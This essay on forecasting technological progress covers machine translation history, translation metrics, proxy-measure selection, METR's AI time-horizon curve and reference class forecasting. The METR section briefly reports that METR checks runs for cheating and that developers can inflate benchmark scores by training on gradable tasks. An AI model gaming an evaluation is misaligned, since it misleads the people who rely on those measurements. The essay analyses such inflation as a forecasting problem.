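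Current language models can translate the pen sentence correctly, but this is weak evidence because the example is famous and their training text includes discussions of it. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) includes a more convincing test passage, in which a speaker says that "he" was enthusiastic today and "travelling beautifully". The quoted lines never mention a horse, but the human translator chose a Czech verb meaning "galloped", and the models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol chose one meaning "ran". Google Translate used the verb for going on a journey.

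Occasional failures are also weaker evidence of inferior quality than they seem. Bar-Hillel wrote in his longer survey that human translators make mistakes too, and that he was comparing only averages. By that standard, a machine could sometimes confuse the two meanings of "pen" and still match an average translator by making fewer mistakes elsewhere.

Two of Bar-Hillel's other observations have held up better. The first is that optimists measured progress in a way that overstated how much of the work was done. Suppose a 20-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and a program reduces them to about 80. By that count, the program has done more than 99 percent of the work. But about 80 renderings remain if four words still have three possible meanings each (3⁴ = 81), and those are the hardest words in the sentence. Bar-Hillel thought resolving them would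 take many times the effort already spent.

He also objected to programs that would always print the likeliest translation. When a smooth text has mistakes in 5 percent of its sentences, the reader has few signs of where the mistakes are, so he preferred rough output that showed an editor the alternatives. Developers instead chose to print the likeliest translation, and fluent mistakes are now a familiar problem.

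### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its report, ALPAC (1966), addressed the narrow question of whether machine translation could help the government read Russian documents faster, better or more cheaply.

To judge accuracy, ALPAC relied on a 1965 study in which people read the same Russian documents in three versions: human translations, raw output from the Air Force's machine, and the same output after editing. The table compares the machine versions with the human one.

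| Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The machine did not save time either. The Air Force system took 109 days on average to process a document, while outside contractors usually took 65 days, plus 1.3 days for every thousand words. The delays came from editing, production and waiting between steps, so a faster computer would hardly have helped. Edited machine translation cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for contractors, and a government service that produced better translations charged $16 per thousand English words.

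ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It used "machine translation" to mean producing useful text without human editing. The committee conceded that nobody could rule out a sudden success, but thought one very unlikely. It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at MIT. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but wrote that it required basic knowledge nobody had, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would get it.

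In one comparison, ALPAC printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside output from 1964 and later, and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. The comparison was unfair because the 1954 program had been built to translate those particular sentences, while the later systems had to translate an article on space biology that nobody had prepared them for. Hutchins adds that two of the four later systems were still experimental. Anyone who had plotted readability over time from these samples would have concluded that ten years of research had made translation worse.

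The ALPAC report influenced the outcome it predicted, so the decades of poor machine translation that followed don't clearly vindicate the committee. Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years, which partly explains the slow progress. As with the 1976 fusion plan, no one knows what better funding would have produced.

The cuts do not fully explain why machines failed to match human translators. Georgetown's project had received no money since 1963, and projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had already ended by 1964. Two others, at Wayne State University and the University of Texas, continued into the 1970s. Research groups in the Soviet Union, Japan and most of Europe, whose budgets no American committee controlled, also failed to produce translations of human quality in the following decades. More American money would probably have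 produced useful aids sooner, but it is unlikely to have brought human quality much before the 2010s, because the methods that came close needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in 1970.

### Why quality resisted measurement

Bar-Hillel and ALPAC had both noticed that nobody could measure translation quality. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1962 that no serious criterion for comparing translations was in view, and ALPAC asked for practical methods of evaluation.

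Researchers gained a cheap automatic score in 2002, when Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, the score based on runs of words shared with a human translation (the reference). Let p₁ be the share of the machine's single words that also appear in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word runs, and so on up to four. A run counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" earns nothing extra. Then:

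BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor B penalizes translations that are shorter than the reference. If the machine's text has c words and the reference has r, B equals 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is less than r.

Suppose the reference translation is "They determined the quality of the coal". One system writes "angle" instead of "coal", the mistake that the 1954 rules were designed to avoid. Another gets the meaning right in different words.

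| Machine translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They determined the quality of the angle | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.81 |
| They established how good the coal was | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BLEU is less harsh in normal use than in this example. Papineni and colleagues intended it for whole test sets, where the counts are pooled and one sentence that shares no four-word run with a reference lowers the score only slightly. They also allowed for several reference translations. But a system still loses points for legitimate rewording and loses few for one wrong word that ruins a sentence.

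BLEU scores also cannot be compared across languages or test sets, and no particular score marks human quality, since even a second human translator would score well below 1. Zouhar and colleagues note that scores based on shared words agree less well with human judgment as translations improve, so BLEU becomes less reliable for forecasters as machine translation approaches human quality.

Newer automatic scores use neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They match human judgments better than older scores do, but their scales are arbitrary. One version of COMET, a widely used score of this kind, gives most translations between 60 and 80 percent. Developers can also train a system specifically to get a high score.

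Human ratings avoid that problem but cost much more, and raters in one study may be stricter than raters in another. Researchers therefore have to rate older systems again alongside each new one, and nobody has a long performance curve based on human ratings. The field has decades of rankings, which show which systems were ahead each year but not how much they still had to improve.

### The human-parity dispute of 2018

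In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched human translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings people gave to machine translations and to human translations. Bilingual raters scored single sentences from a standard set of news stories, and the best versions of the system met this definition.

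Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk replied within months in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with human translations, either one sentence at a time or as whole articles. When judging single sentences for accuracy, the translators preferred the machine translation in 50 percent of cases and the human one in 41 percent, a difference that chance could explain. When judging whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the human translation in 52 percent of cases and the machine translation in 37 percent. They preferred the human translations for fluency in both settings.

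Readers can notice mistakes in a whole article that they would miss in single sentences. A system that translates each sentence separately can give one company two different names, or choose a pronoun that fits its own sentence but not the one before.

Microsoft's result was correct by its own definition. But failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of equality than showing that there is none, and readers rarely want sentences translated in isolation.

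### The tests of 2025 and 2026

The main regular test is a competition at the Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT. Its organizers now treat automatic scores as provisional, and human ratings decide the official result. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favor systems that produce many candidate translations and use an automatic score to choose among them.

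For 2026, the organizers had raters evaluate several translations of the same text at once, a method presented in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). ESA stands for error span annotation, in which raters mark the faulty parts of a translation and give it an overall score. The conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes tests of gender bias, legal terms and cases where a model refuses to translate. The organizers of a separate contest on technical vocabulary concluded that finding the right terms is harder than using them.

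Human translations have also become less useful as a fixed standard. According to WMT (2026), any reference translations available to the 2026 scoring programs were machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. Comparison with such references cannot show whether a machine translates as well as a person working alone.

The passage about the horse comes from the 2026 competition, and its scores show how much the measures can disagree. The automatic score ranked Google Translate first of the four versions, at 86 percent, while human raters ranked it last, at 70 percent. The raters gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 percent and the human translator 90 percent. One passage is not enough to judge average quality, but it shows that a machine can clearly beat a human translator on ordinary text.

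Zouhar and colleagues think that standard tests have become too easy to distinguish between the best systems. They collected 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading models had translated incorrectly, and gave each at least one written rule that a correct translation must satisfy. One input is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for female nurses, although holders of a men's record are men. Like Bar-Hillel's example from 66 years earlier, the sentence requires knowledge of the world to translate correctly. A newer model may well get it right.

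Judging a translation can take as much skill as producing it, an old difficulty that the written rules address. A judge who would have missed the problem with the nurses can still check their gender when told to. The score is the percentage of inputs on which a system satisfies every rule, so 100 percent has a definite meaning. The score does not measure ordinary translation quality, because contributors chose the inputs for their difficulty. Zouhar and colleagues plan to keep adding examples, so a forecaster would have to specify one release of the test.

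### Three dates for success

The verdict on each early forecaster depends on which achievement counts as the target.

| Target | When machines reached it | Dostert, 1954 | Bar-Hillel, 1952–1962 | ALPAC, 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers get the gist | About 1963 for some scientists, 1997 for the public | A few years too early | Right that it was possible | Too dismissive |
| Professionals routinely edit machine drafts | 1960s at high cost, 1977 for weather reports, 2010s widely | Too early by a decade or more | Too early in 1960 | Right about its own time |
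| Equal to a good translator | Disputed since 2018 | No forecast | Right for decades, but "never" looks wrong | Right for about 50 years |

Machine translation first became useful for getting the gist of a text. The study that ALPAC used found that readers of raw machine output were only 10 to 16 percent less accurate than readers of human translations. Many people would call that useful, but ALPAC disagreed because readers found the output slow and painful to read, and because the government could easily get better translations. Most people had no translator, and from 1997 many of them used a free website called Babel Fish despite its mistakes.

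Machine translation with human editing is harder to date, because the Air Force was already using it in the 1960s, though it cost more than hiring contractors. From 1977 Canada's weather service translated its forecasts with the Météo system, and people checked the results. General use came much later, and the first international standard for editing machine translations dates from 2017. Bar-Hillel, though famous for his pessimism, was too optimistic about this goal, which he considered realistic. He wrote in 1960 that commercial centers combining machines and editors stood a serious chance within a few years, but by 1962 he no longer thought them economical.

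There is no general agreement on when machines first translated as well as a good human translator. 2018 is a reasonable date for single news sentences between major languages. The date is later for whole documents, and machines may not have reached that level yet for many smaller languages. Bar-Hillel's statement that accurate automatic translation was out of reach for "the foreseeable future" held for more than sixty years. His later claim that machines would never come close has proved wrong for at least some languages and kinds of text.

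Yngve's letter to ALPAC holds up best under all three definitions. He expected fully automatic translation to become feasible eventually, but only after new basic knowledge was gained, and he expected it to be cheap by then because computers were improving so quickly. But he gave no date, so he could hardly have been proved wrong, and an agency deciding in 1966 how long to keep funding the research would have learned little from him about when to expect a result.

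## How can a forecaster choose among rival measures?

Researchers in fusion, quantum computing, protein structure and machine translation all had numbers to plot, and different numbers often implied different dates for a breakthrough. A smooth record is not enough reason to choose one measure over another, because a measure can change regularly without having much to do with the target.

### Two perfect curves

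Suppose a company is developing a robot that can look after a house on its own, and its engineers track two measures. The time the robot works between breakdowns grows by 40 percent a year and must rise 1,000-fold. The number of chores it can do doubles every year and must rise 30-fold. The wait in each case is:

years = ln(required rise) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

For breakdowns, this gives 6.91 / 0.336, or about 20.5 years. For chores, it gives 3.40 / 0.693, or about 5 years.

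Suppose that both records lie exactly on their trend lines. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, K is then zero, so the expected error of each forecast is zero, but the forecasts are still more than 15 years apart. The forecaster cannot use goodness of fit to choose between them, because it shows how well each line predicts its own measure, and the disagreement is over which measure determines when the robot is ready. If households insist on both reliability and a full range of chores, they will wait 20.5 years, and the chore curve does not affect the date. If the company can cheaply send someone to repair a broken robot, the wait may be closer to 5 years. The forecaster has to find out what households would accept in order to choose.

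### Tests for a measure

A good proxy measure tracks the target, has a known and stable threshold, does not saturate early and is hard to inflate. Its past values would also have forecast its later ones.

A forecaster can check whether a measure tracks the target by imagining that the measure hit its threshold tomorrow. If people could still reasonably deny that the target had been reached, the measure covers only part of it. BLEU fails this test because a translation system can raise its BLEU score while getting the meaning of a sentence wrong. The forecaster can also ask whether the target could be reached while the measure stayed low.

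Physicists know the triple product at which a plasma heats itself, so that threshold is sound. Sevilla and Riedel's threshold of 4,100 generalized logical qubits went out of date as programmers found ways to factor numbers with fewer qubits. An error in the threshold shifts the forecast date more when the measure grows slowly. If the true requirement is a tenth of what the engineers think, the robot's range of chores will be sufficient 3.3 years earlier than forecast, and its reliability, which grows more slowly, will be sufficient 6.8 years earlier.

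A measure saturates when the best performers approach the top of its scale. GDT_TS cannot exceed 100, so it has little room to show further progress on single proteins. Researchers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but the harder test usually has too few past results to extrapolate from.

A measure is easier to inflate when the people who report it also choose the examples. Competitors in the protein contest had to predict structures they had never seen, while some experimenters who factored numbers on quantum computers picked numbers that were easy to factor.

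In the last and most mechanical test, the forecaster hides the recent part of the record, extrapolates from the rest and compares the forecast with what happened. This is the only test that a measure can pass on statistics alone, and both of the robot's measures would pass it perfectly.

The test of whether a measure tracks the target deserves the most weight, because a measure that fails it is of little use however well it does on the other tests. Researchers can often repair a measure that saturates or is easy to inflate, for example by writing harder questions and keeping them secret.

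### Whether a jump appears depends on the measure

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for discontinuities, which *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) defines as advances that came at least ten years earlier than the preceding trend implied. For each trend, the researchers took the successive record values of one measure, extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. By April 2020 they had examined 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress. Because they had asked people to suggest likely discontinuities, these figures probably overstate how common discontinuities are.

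One of Korzekwa's examples is the George Washington Bridge. From 1826 to 1929 the record span for a suspension bridge rose from 176 to 564 meters, or 3.8 meters a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at that rate. This calculation assumes that spans grow by a fixed number of meters each year. If they grow by a fixed percentage instead, the earlier trend is 1.1 percent a year, and the same 500 meters would have taken about 56 years. The bridge is decades ahead of the trend under either assumption, but more than a century ahead only under the first.

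Forecasters at the time could not always tell whether a trend was linear or exponential. The speed of steamships crossing the Atlantic seemed to be growing exponentially until later voyages showed that the growth was linear. On the linear trend, ships would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. Korzekwa notes that someone forecasting before the flight would have expected a much shorter wait, and so would have been wrong by much less.

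The choice of which quantity to track matters as much as the shape of the trend line. AI Impacts found that the first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The first measure would matter to a general planning a single air raid, and the second to a treasury official comparing ways to destroy the same area.

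A measure can also jump by a large amount without surprising anyone who knows the details. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked very badly. The second worked about as well as other good cables of its day, and by AI Impacts' method it was nearly as large an advance over the first cable as the first had been over mail sent by ship. Korzekwa points out that a sensible forecaster would have asked how long it would take to get a normal cable working and who would pay for the next expedition, rather than drawing a line through those points. AI Impacts chose to describe what happened to each measure because reconstructing what people would have predicted requires much more guesswork. The ten events therefore do not show how often a well-informed forecaster would have been surprised.

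### Responses and their costs

A forecaster who has no single good measure can combine several into a composite index. Suppose the robot engineers weight their two measures equally by multiplying them and taking the square root. The index grows by a factor of √(1.4 × 2), or 1.67, each year and must rise by a factor of √(1,000 × 30), or 173, which takes 10 years. By then the robot can do about 1,000 times as many chores as today, although it needed to do only 30 times as many. It works only 29 times as long between breakdowns, although it needs to work 1,000 times as long. The index still reaches its target because the surplus in chores offsets the shortfall in reliability. If the target requires every component, the forecaster should follow the one that will take longest to reach its required level, not the average.

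Composites are more useful when the components are noisy measures of the same thing, or when each covers only part of the range. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks (standard tests) by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. This puts old models tested on easy benchmarks and new models tested on hard ones on the same scale. The units have no everyday meaning, so it is hard to say which value corresponds to a particular target. A composite also keeps any bias that its components share. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures, including this index, and finds a clear acceleration around the release of reasoning models in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If all four measures lean toward programming and mathematics, their agreement is weaker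 evidence of a general acceleration than it appears to be.

A forecaster can also keep the measures separate and give each a probability of being the one that determines the date. With equal weights, the average wait for the robot is 12.7 years, but neither curve implies that anything will happen then. It is more honest to report a 50 percent chance of about 5 years and a 50 percent chance of about 20. The weights are a matter of judgment, and the list may leave out the measure that matters. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suspects that people forecasting AI often do not have the correct hypothesis on their list, and cites the widespread failure to foresee large language models. A forecaster can allow for this by reserving some probability for "none of these".

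A forecaster can at first avoid choosing a curve by working back from the target. The forecaster lists everything a finished product needs, estimates when each part will be ready and takes the latest date. Wurzel and Hsu used this kind of reasoning to show how far scientific breakeven is from a working power plant. The method is weak because it depends on somebody knowing what the target requires. The list can be too short or too long. The organizers of the protein contest, for example, included too much when they assumed that accurate models would require physical simulation.

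### Milestones and conditional questions

Forecasters can also replace the curve with dated milestones, as the National Academies did for quantum computing. A milestone is informative only if people with different views expect different results. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to two views: that the arrival of a finished household robot depends on how many chores it can do, and that it depends on how reliably it works. The forecaster could ask whether, within two years, 1,000 households will pay for a robot that still breaks down every week. Someone who holds the first view might answer 90 percent, and someone who holds the second 10 percent. If it happens, the forecaster should raise the probability of the first view from 50 to 90 percent, and also raise the chance of a finished robot within ten years. If it doesn't, the probability of the first view should fall to 10 percent, and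 the chance of a finished robot should fall too. Asking whether the robot will learn more chores next year wouldn't help, because both sides expect it to.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more useful, has turned this idea into a procedure called conditional trees. An expert starts from a distant outcome T and names an earlier event M that would strongly change its probability. The expert then estimates the probability of T if M happens and if it does not, and repeats the process with later events along each branch. The estimates have to satisfy:

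P(T) = P(M) × P(T if M) + P(not M) × P(T if not M)

In the robot example, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

In 2024 the institute published a test of the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Its researchers drew up 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three skilled general forecasters, then asked eight skilled forecasters how much the answers would change their view. By their estimates, the questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The forecasters may learn more or less than they expected, and their forecasts may not become more accurate.

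Trees also require many estimates. Three successive yes-or-no events create eight branches, and only one will happen, so nobody can score the estimates on the other seven.

### Writing a rule for a disputed finish line

Milestones need resolution criteria, and so does the target. People could disagree in 2040 about whether the forecast "Household robots will be common by 2040" had come true. A usable version might set two conditions to be met before January 1, 2040. At least 10,000 households in one country must have bought a particular model of robot, and in an independent trial covering at least 100 homes, that model must have cooked, cleaned and done laundry for 30 days with at most one repair visit. The writer also has to say who will judge the evidence and what happens if nobody runs a trial. Otherwise, the forecast could be judged wrong for lack of a trial even if capable robots were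 in use.

If people disagree about what counts as reaching the target, the question writer can ask about a lenient and a strict version. Suppose a forecaster gives 70 percent to the lenient version and 25 percent to the strict one, and anything that meets the strict version also meets the lenient one. There is then a 45 percent chance that only the lenient version will be met by the deadline, in which case people could still argue over whether the target has been reached. Two such questions about ignition at the National Ignition Facility would have separated disagreement about what "ignition" means from disagreement about what the lasers could achieve.

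Sempere explains why such rules are hard to write for AI. One colleague knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Forecasters can leave the term vague and accept that they are predicting slightly different things, or work hard to define it precisely. Technical terms are also hard to define. The number of calculations a dollar buys depends on how precise each calculation is, whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts once or twice, and what a dollar means when an AI company's investors are also its suppliers.

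A question about the share of existing tasks that machines perform could miss much of the change that machines bring. For example, a restaurant owner may design a new menu that machines can prepare instead of automating the old one, and portable music players gave people a new way to listen without automating concert halls.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, dealt with vague concepts by asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. Sempere thinks this captures a fuzzy idea better than any single question. But it costs more, and forecasters may find a series of near-identical questions dull. It also does not help with ideas as unclear as "disempowering humanity".

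Even a precisely worded question may resolve only after the answer has stopped being useful. A question about what would happen without precautions never resolves if a forecast of danger leads people to take them. Forecasters can instead predict what another group will forecast in a year, but their predictions are then scored against a forecast rather than the outcome. Long waits also favor people who ignore small risks. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance each year, forecasters who always say zero will usually have a better record for decades than those who say 2 percent.

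Sempere adds that forecasters are mostly unpaid and tend to spend little time on each question, and that few AI questions help anyone make a specific decision. Sempere still concludes that forecasting does reasonably well compared with other ways people have tried to understand the future of AI.

### The time horizons of AI models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains what is probably the most closely watched performance curve in AI. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure behind it. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes half the time. If a task takes a person time t, METR estimates a model's chance of success as:

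P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model can work by itself, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

In METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. A forecaster can check which earlier trend would have predicted this rise. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of 7 months over the long run and possibly 4 months for 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated about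 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Long-run average | 7 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days | January to August 2025 | 23 hours |
| 4 months | 2024, METR's faster estimate | 32 hours |

The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of almost four, while those from the two faster rates were close. A forecaster in March 2025 would have known that progress might be speeding up, but the estimates for 2024 alone ranged from four months to six. Cotra (2026) describes the same difficulty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the prediction was much too low. The horizon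 measured in November was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

The growth rate has also changed little when outsiders have reanalyzed the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off. At one doubling every 3.6 months, such an error shifts a forecast by only about four months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

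*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needed to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the curve weaker evidence of steady progress. It doesn't explain how fast the horizon has grown since March 2025, because the horizon was already above 30 minutes by then.

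Saturation has been a more immediate problem. To find the point at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. Cotra reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model with a horizon of about 12 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. From May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November report used longer tasks, which helps until models master those too.

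Companies could also inflate the measure, perhaps without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models stood in 2025, and that the topics of these tasks were public. One reply to the post was that the case for current horizons also rests on the preceding six-year trend and on similar exponential trends in other data sets. This defends the long trend well, but not any single model's score. METR checks suspicious runs for cheating, but METR (2026) acknowledges a deeper problem, which is that developers can train a model on anything a computer can grade. This makes it hard to write gradable tasks that do not overstate how well the model will do elsewhere.

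The threshold is unclear for most of the targets people care about. In METR's example, an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or it might be able to do the person's job independently. Results on the tasks can't show which is true, because none of the tasks involves back-and-forth with a human. Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster and faster, since an AI that could do everything a person can would have no limit on its horizon. METR notes that in one prominent model of AI progress, the assumption about how quickly growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

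The hardest question is how well the horizon tracks work outside the test. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model in the original study passed 30 percent on the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but Naam (2026) makes a similar objection with recent figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that, at a success rate of 80 percent, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put OpenAI's internal horizon about 18 months behind the benchmark one.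 But Naam finds that the internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

METR's November report also included tasks that cannot be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. When they ran their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

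These results are good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and there is no common scale for comparing the two rates of improvement. A rejected paper counts as a failure whether it was hopeless or nearly acceptable, so several years of rejections could hide steady progress. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials regularly with newer models. If they also have reviewers grade the quality of each paper against a fixed standard, forecasters will be able to start plotting progress in open-ended research.

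## Which past technologies should a new one be compared with?

A forecaster who trusts none of the available performance curves can ask how similar projects or technologies turned out. Planners of railways and bridges have good reason to use this method, called the outside view, because they can look up hundreds of finished projects. Someone forecasting a new technology first has to decide which old ones resemble it, and different choices can lead to opposite forecasts.

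### From a school curriculum to railways

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team that was writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. The members wrote down estimates of how long it would take, which ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared, and he said that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum, as Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

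The expert knew how the other teams had done, but his own first estimate was as hopeful as everyone else's. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes this as a general tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already worked on a remedy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department. The forecaster moves the best guess toward the average of similar cases and widens the range of possible outcomes toward the range seen in those cases.

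Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg's records show how far final costs, adjusted for inflation, exceeded forecasts.

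| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 |

If engineers estimate that a rail line will cost $1 billion, and nothing sets it apart from earlier lines, the city should expect to pay about $1.45 billion. The British government adopted this method of adjusting cost estimates for large transport projects in 2004, and planners first used it on a tram line in Edinburgh.

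The method suits construction partly because the errors have a stable cause. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and planners who deliberately understate costs to win approval. If poor data or poor models were to blame instead, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, and forecasts would have improved over the 70 years of cost records, but neither happened. Optimism and deliberate understatement are likely to affect the next project as they affected the last, so a planner can correct for them without knowing what will go wrong.

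Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them but use familiar technology, such as a city's first metro, since other cities have built many. He concedes that the right reference class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. The first fusion plant will have this problem, because no one has built one before.

Evidence from other kinds of forecasting is less direct. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers tested a one-hour training course in a randomized trial. The course taught the outside view along with probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid biases, so the trial could not show how much the outside view contributed by itself.

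### One case, many classes

The couple waiting for a new kitchen have a builder who finished four of his last ten kitchens on time. Suppose their house is old, and builders across the city finished 70 of 100 kitchens in old houses on time. Their kitchen belongs to both classes, so its base rate is 40 percent or 70 percent, depending on which class the couple use.

In general, a case belongs to two classes, A and B, neither of which contains the other, and an event F is more common in one than in the other:

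P(F if A) ≠ P(F if B)

The forecaster wants P(F if A and B), the rate among cases that belong to both classes. If the builder has never worked in an old house, the couple have no data on that rate, and they can't work it out from the other two rates because he might be unusually good or bad with old houses. This is the reference class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named in the 1940s. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it is also a problem for people who do not define probability as a frequency.

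Narrowing the class does not solve the problem. The more closely the couple require past kitchens to match theirs, the fewer they will find, and none will match in every respect. According to an article in McKinsey Quarterly, a suitable class might contain five cases or 500, and choosing it is partly an art.

Forecasters who make many predictions can sometimes test their choice of reference class. If two insurers use different classes and disagree about thousands of customers, they can check after a year whose rates were wrong. A forecaster predicting the arrival of one technology cannot test their choice this way.

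The choice of class also matters less when the classes give similar estimates. A rail line mostly in tunnels could belong to either of the first two classes in Flyvbjerg's table, so its planners might add 45 percent or 34 percent to the budget. Either would be better than adding nothing. The usual comparisons for artificial intelligence give estimates that differ much more.

### Is AI like fusion, flight or the electric motor?

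People who forecast advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, often compare it with one of three groups of technologies.

| Comparison | What it predicts | Feature that carries the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Dates will keep slipping, perhaps for decades | A long history of confident promises |
| Flight and the nuclear chain reaction | It may arrive suddenly, soon after experts have dismissed it | A threshold below which almost nothing works |
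| Ordinary technologies, such as the electric motor | Its effects will take decades to spread | People and organizations have to change how they work |

The comparison with fusion is weak unless it identifies a cause of delay that both technologies share. Fusion's larger machines had to wait for government money, while AI companies sell products at every stage and can use the sales to raise money for the next. If funding was the main cause of fusion's delays, AI does not share that problem. The comparison is stronger if the main cause was that the hardest engineering remained after success in the laboratory. AI's weak results on open-ended work could then correspond to fusion's lack of a working power plant.

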